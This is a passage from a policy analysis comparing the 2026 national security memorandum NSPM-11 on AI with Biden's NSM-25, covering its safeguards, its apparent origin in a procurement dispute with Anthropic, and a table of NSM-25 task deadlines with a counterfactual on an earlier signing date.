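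NSPM-11 has some safeguards of its own. It bars the national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC, which had signed the 2024 letter to Sullivan and Reed, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies got little information on how to meet these obligations.

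Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Michael Horowitz, who had helped write the Biden-era policies, as seeing "a lot more continuity here than change" behind the rhetoric. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led Project Maven, also did not consider the memo a dramatic break, and he approved of its emphasis on testing and control.

Both views can be right. The two presidents had similar goals for testing, and both wanted the rules for national security systems to resemble OMB's. But NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the framework's detailed list of bans or its minimum practices for high-impact uses, so its effect on people's rights depends heavily on the policy that officials still had to write.

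### Where NSPM-11 came from

No earlier order is known to have required NSPM-11. Trump opened it by claiming authority under the Constitution and the laws, and cited no instruction to prepare it. Executive Order 14179 had called for an AI action plan but not a memorandum, and Trump released that plan in July 2025.

If an executive order required NSPM-11, the most likely one is Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks from that order, such as setting up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, but writing a national security memorandum is not among them. The report calls NSPM-11 only "a related document". Three days would also have been very little time to write the memorandum.

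Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense traced it to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial large language model authorised for classified networks. In February 2026, after reports that Claude had helped to plan military operations against Venezuela and Iran, Anthropic raised questions about this use. Officials responded by calling the company a "supply chain risk", cancelling its federal contracts and switching to other suppliers. Anthropic challenged the decision in two lawsuits.

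NSPM-11 names no company, but several of its provisions fit this history. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they receive a waiver, which can last up to a year. Shanahan said there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that it came from the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, thought it had less to do with the lawsuits than with the government's dependence on single suppliers.

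The Trump administration's fact sheet also mentions single suppliers, but it blames Biden, claiming that NSM-25 "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". But Biden's memorandum aimed to change the purchasing rules so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems" in a competitive market. The recommendations for doing this were not due until May 2025, when Trump was president. NSM-25 may have failed to prevent dependence on one company, but it is hard to find anything in the public text that encouraged it.

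NSM-25 began with a published instruction and a deadline, but NSPM-11, as far as is known, had neither. It seems to have arisen at least partly from a dispute with one supplier. Outsiders therefore have no clause like Section 4.8 to compare the finished memorandum with.

### The memorandum's deadlines for agencies

Shaw counted more than 80 mandatory assignments in NSM-25. Many were ongoing duties, but about 30 in the public text had deadlines counted from the date of signature. The table groups these deadlines by the time allowed and shows when they would have fallen if Biden had signed the memorandum when he received the proposal.

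| Time allowed | Tasks | Example | Actual due date | Due date if signed on 26 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | Working group on buying AI | 23 November 2024 | 25 August 2024 |
| 45 days | 1 | Coordination group of chief AI officers | 8 December 2024 | 9 September 2024 |
| 90 days | 3 | Review of intelligence priorities | 22 January 2025 | 24 October 2024 |
| 120 days | 4 | Strategy for international AI norms | 21 February 2025 | 23 November 2024 |
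| 150 days | 2 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance | 23 March 2025 | 23 December 2024 |
| 180 days | 10 | Departments' own guidance on AI risks | 22 April 2025 | 22 January 2025 |
| 210 days | 2 | Advice on purchasing rules | 22 May 2025 | 21 February 2025 |
| 240 days | 1 | Support for using AI in biosafety | 21 June 2025 | 23 March 2025 |
| 270 days | 4 | Departments' first reports to the President | 21 July 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
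| 365 days | 1 | Joint report on shared systems | 24 October 2025 | 26 July 2025 |
| 540 days | 1 | Guidance on biological and chemical research by computer | 17 April 2026 | 17 January 2026 |

Only the first two tasks fell due while Biden was in office. The 90-day tasks fell due two days after he left. All the first deadlines, including the 540-day one, passed before Trump rescinded the memorandum, so none of these tasks lapsed for lack of time. Trump's officials were formally required to complete 28 of them.

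Little is known about how many of the memorandum's tasks the agencies completed. Shaw predicted that the White House would probably finish the review of intelligence priorities before the inauguration. The AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already gave it access to major new models before release, so it was well placed to test two frontier models by April 2025, but this doesn't prove that it did.

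Agencies may have done the work despite the lack of public evidence. Many of the results were classified tests, internal reviews or reports to the President and his national security adviser, which outsiders would not normally see. The White House had regularly announced progress on the order's tasks, but there is no known equivalent for the memorandum's.

Some of the same work reappears in NSPM-11, which gave officials 120 days to update purchasing procedures, train staff in using AI and set baseline security practices. The earlier versions may never have been finished. Or they may have been finished, but Trump wanted his own or thought that two years of progress in AI had made them obsolete.

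### What an earlier signature would have changed

If Biden had signed the memorandum on 26 July 2024, he would have had 178 days left in office instead of 88. If he had also allowed the same number of days for each task, eleven tasks would have fallen due before he left office instead of two. The nine extra tasks include the classified tests of AI's use in cyberattacks, the equivalent work on nuclear risks and the State Department's strategy for international norms.

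Even if the memorandum had been signed in July, the ten tasks with 180-day deadlines would have been left to Trump, because they would have fallen due on 22 January 2025, two days after the inauguration. The framework's minimum practices for high-impact AI, the rules that mattered most to civil liberties groups, would still have become mandatory under Trump, assuming Biden's officials had published the framework at the same time. A 170-day limit in a July memorandum would have put both deadlines before the inauguration.

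Because the memorandum was signed later, Biden lost the chance to demand results on nine tasks from officials he had appointed. This probably mattered most for the strategy on international norms, which had to promote Biden's approach to AI governance, including the order that Trump revoked. It mattered less for tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks, since Trump's officials had their own reasons to want those tests.

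The calculation can't show that agencies would have finished the nine tasks on time or done them well. It also doesn't show that the tasks went undone, because the memorandum remained in force and much of the work fell to permanent staff who stayed when the administration changed.

It also assumes that the July proposal was ready to sign and had the same deadlines as the October text. If agencies were still arguing over it, signing it earlier might have produced a worse document or one with longer deadlines. Biden could also have made up some of the lost time in October by setting shorter deadlines. The three tasks due in 90 days would have been due before his term ended if he had given agencies 85 days instead.

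Finally, Trump could have discarded a strategy paper completed in December 2024 as easily as he could have cancelled an unfinished one. An earlier signature would therefore have been most valuable for tasks that built something harder to abandon, such as a working laboratory for testing AI models, with staff and equipment.
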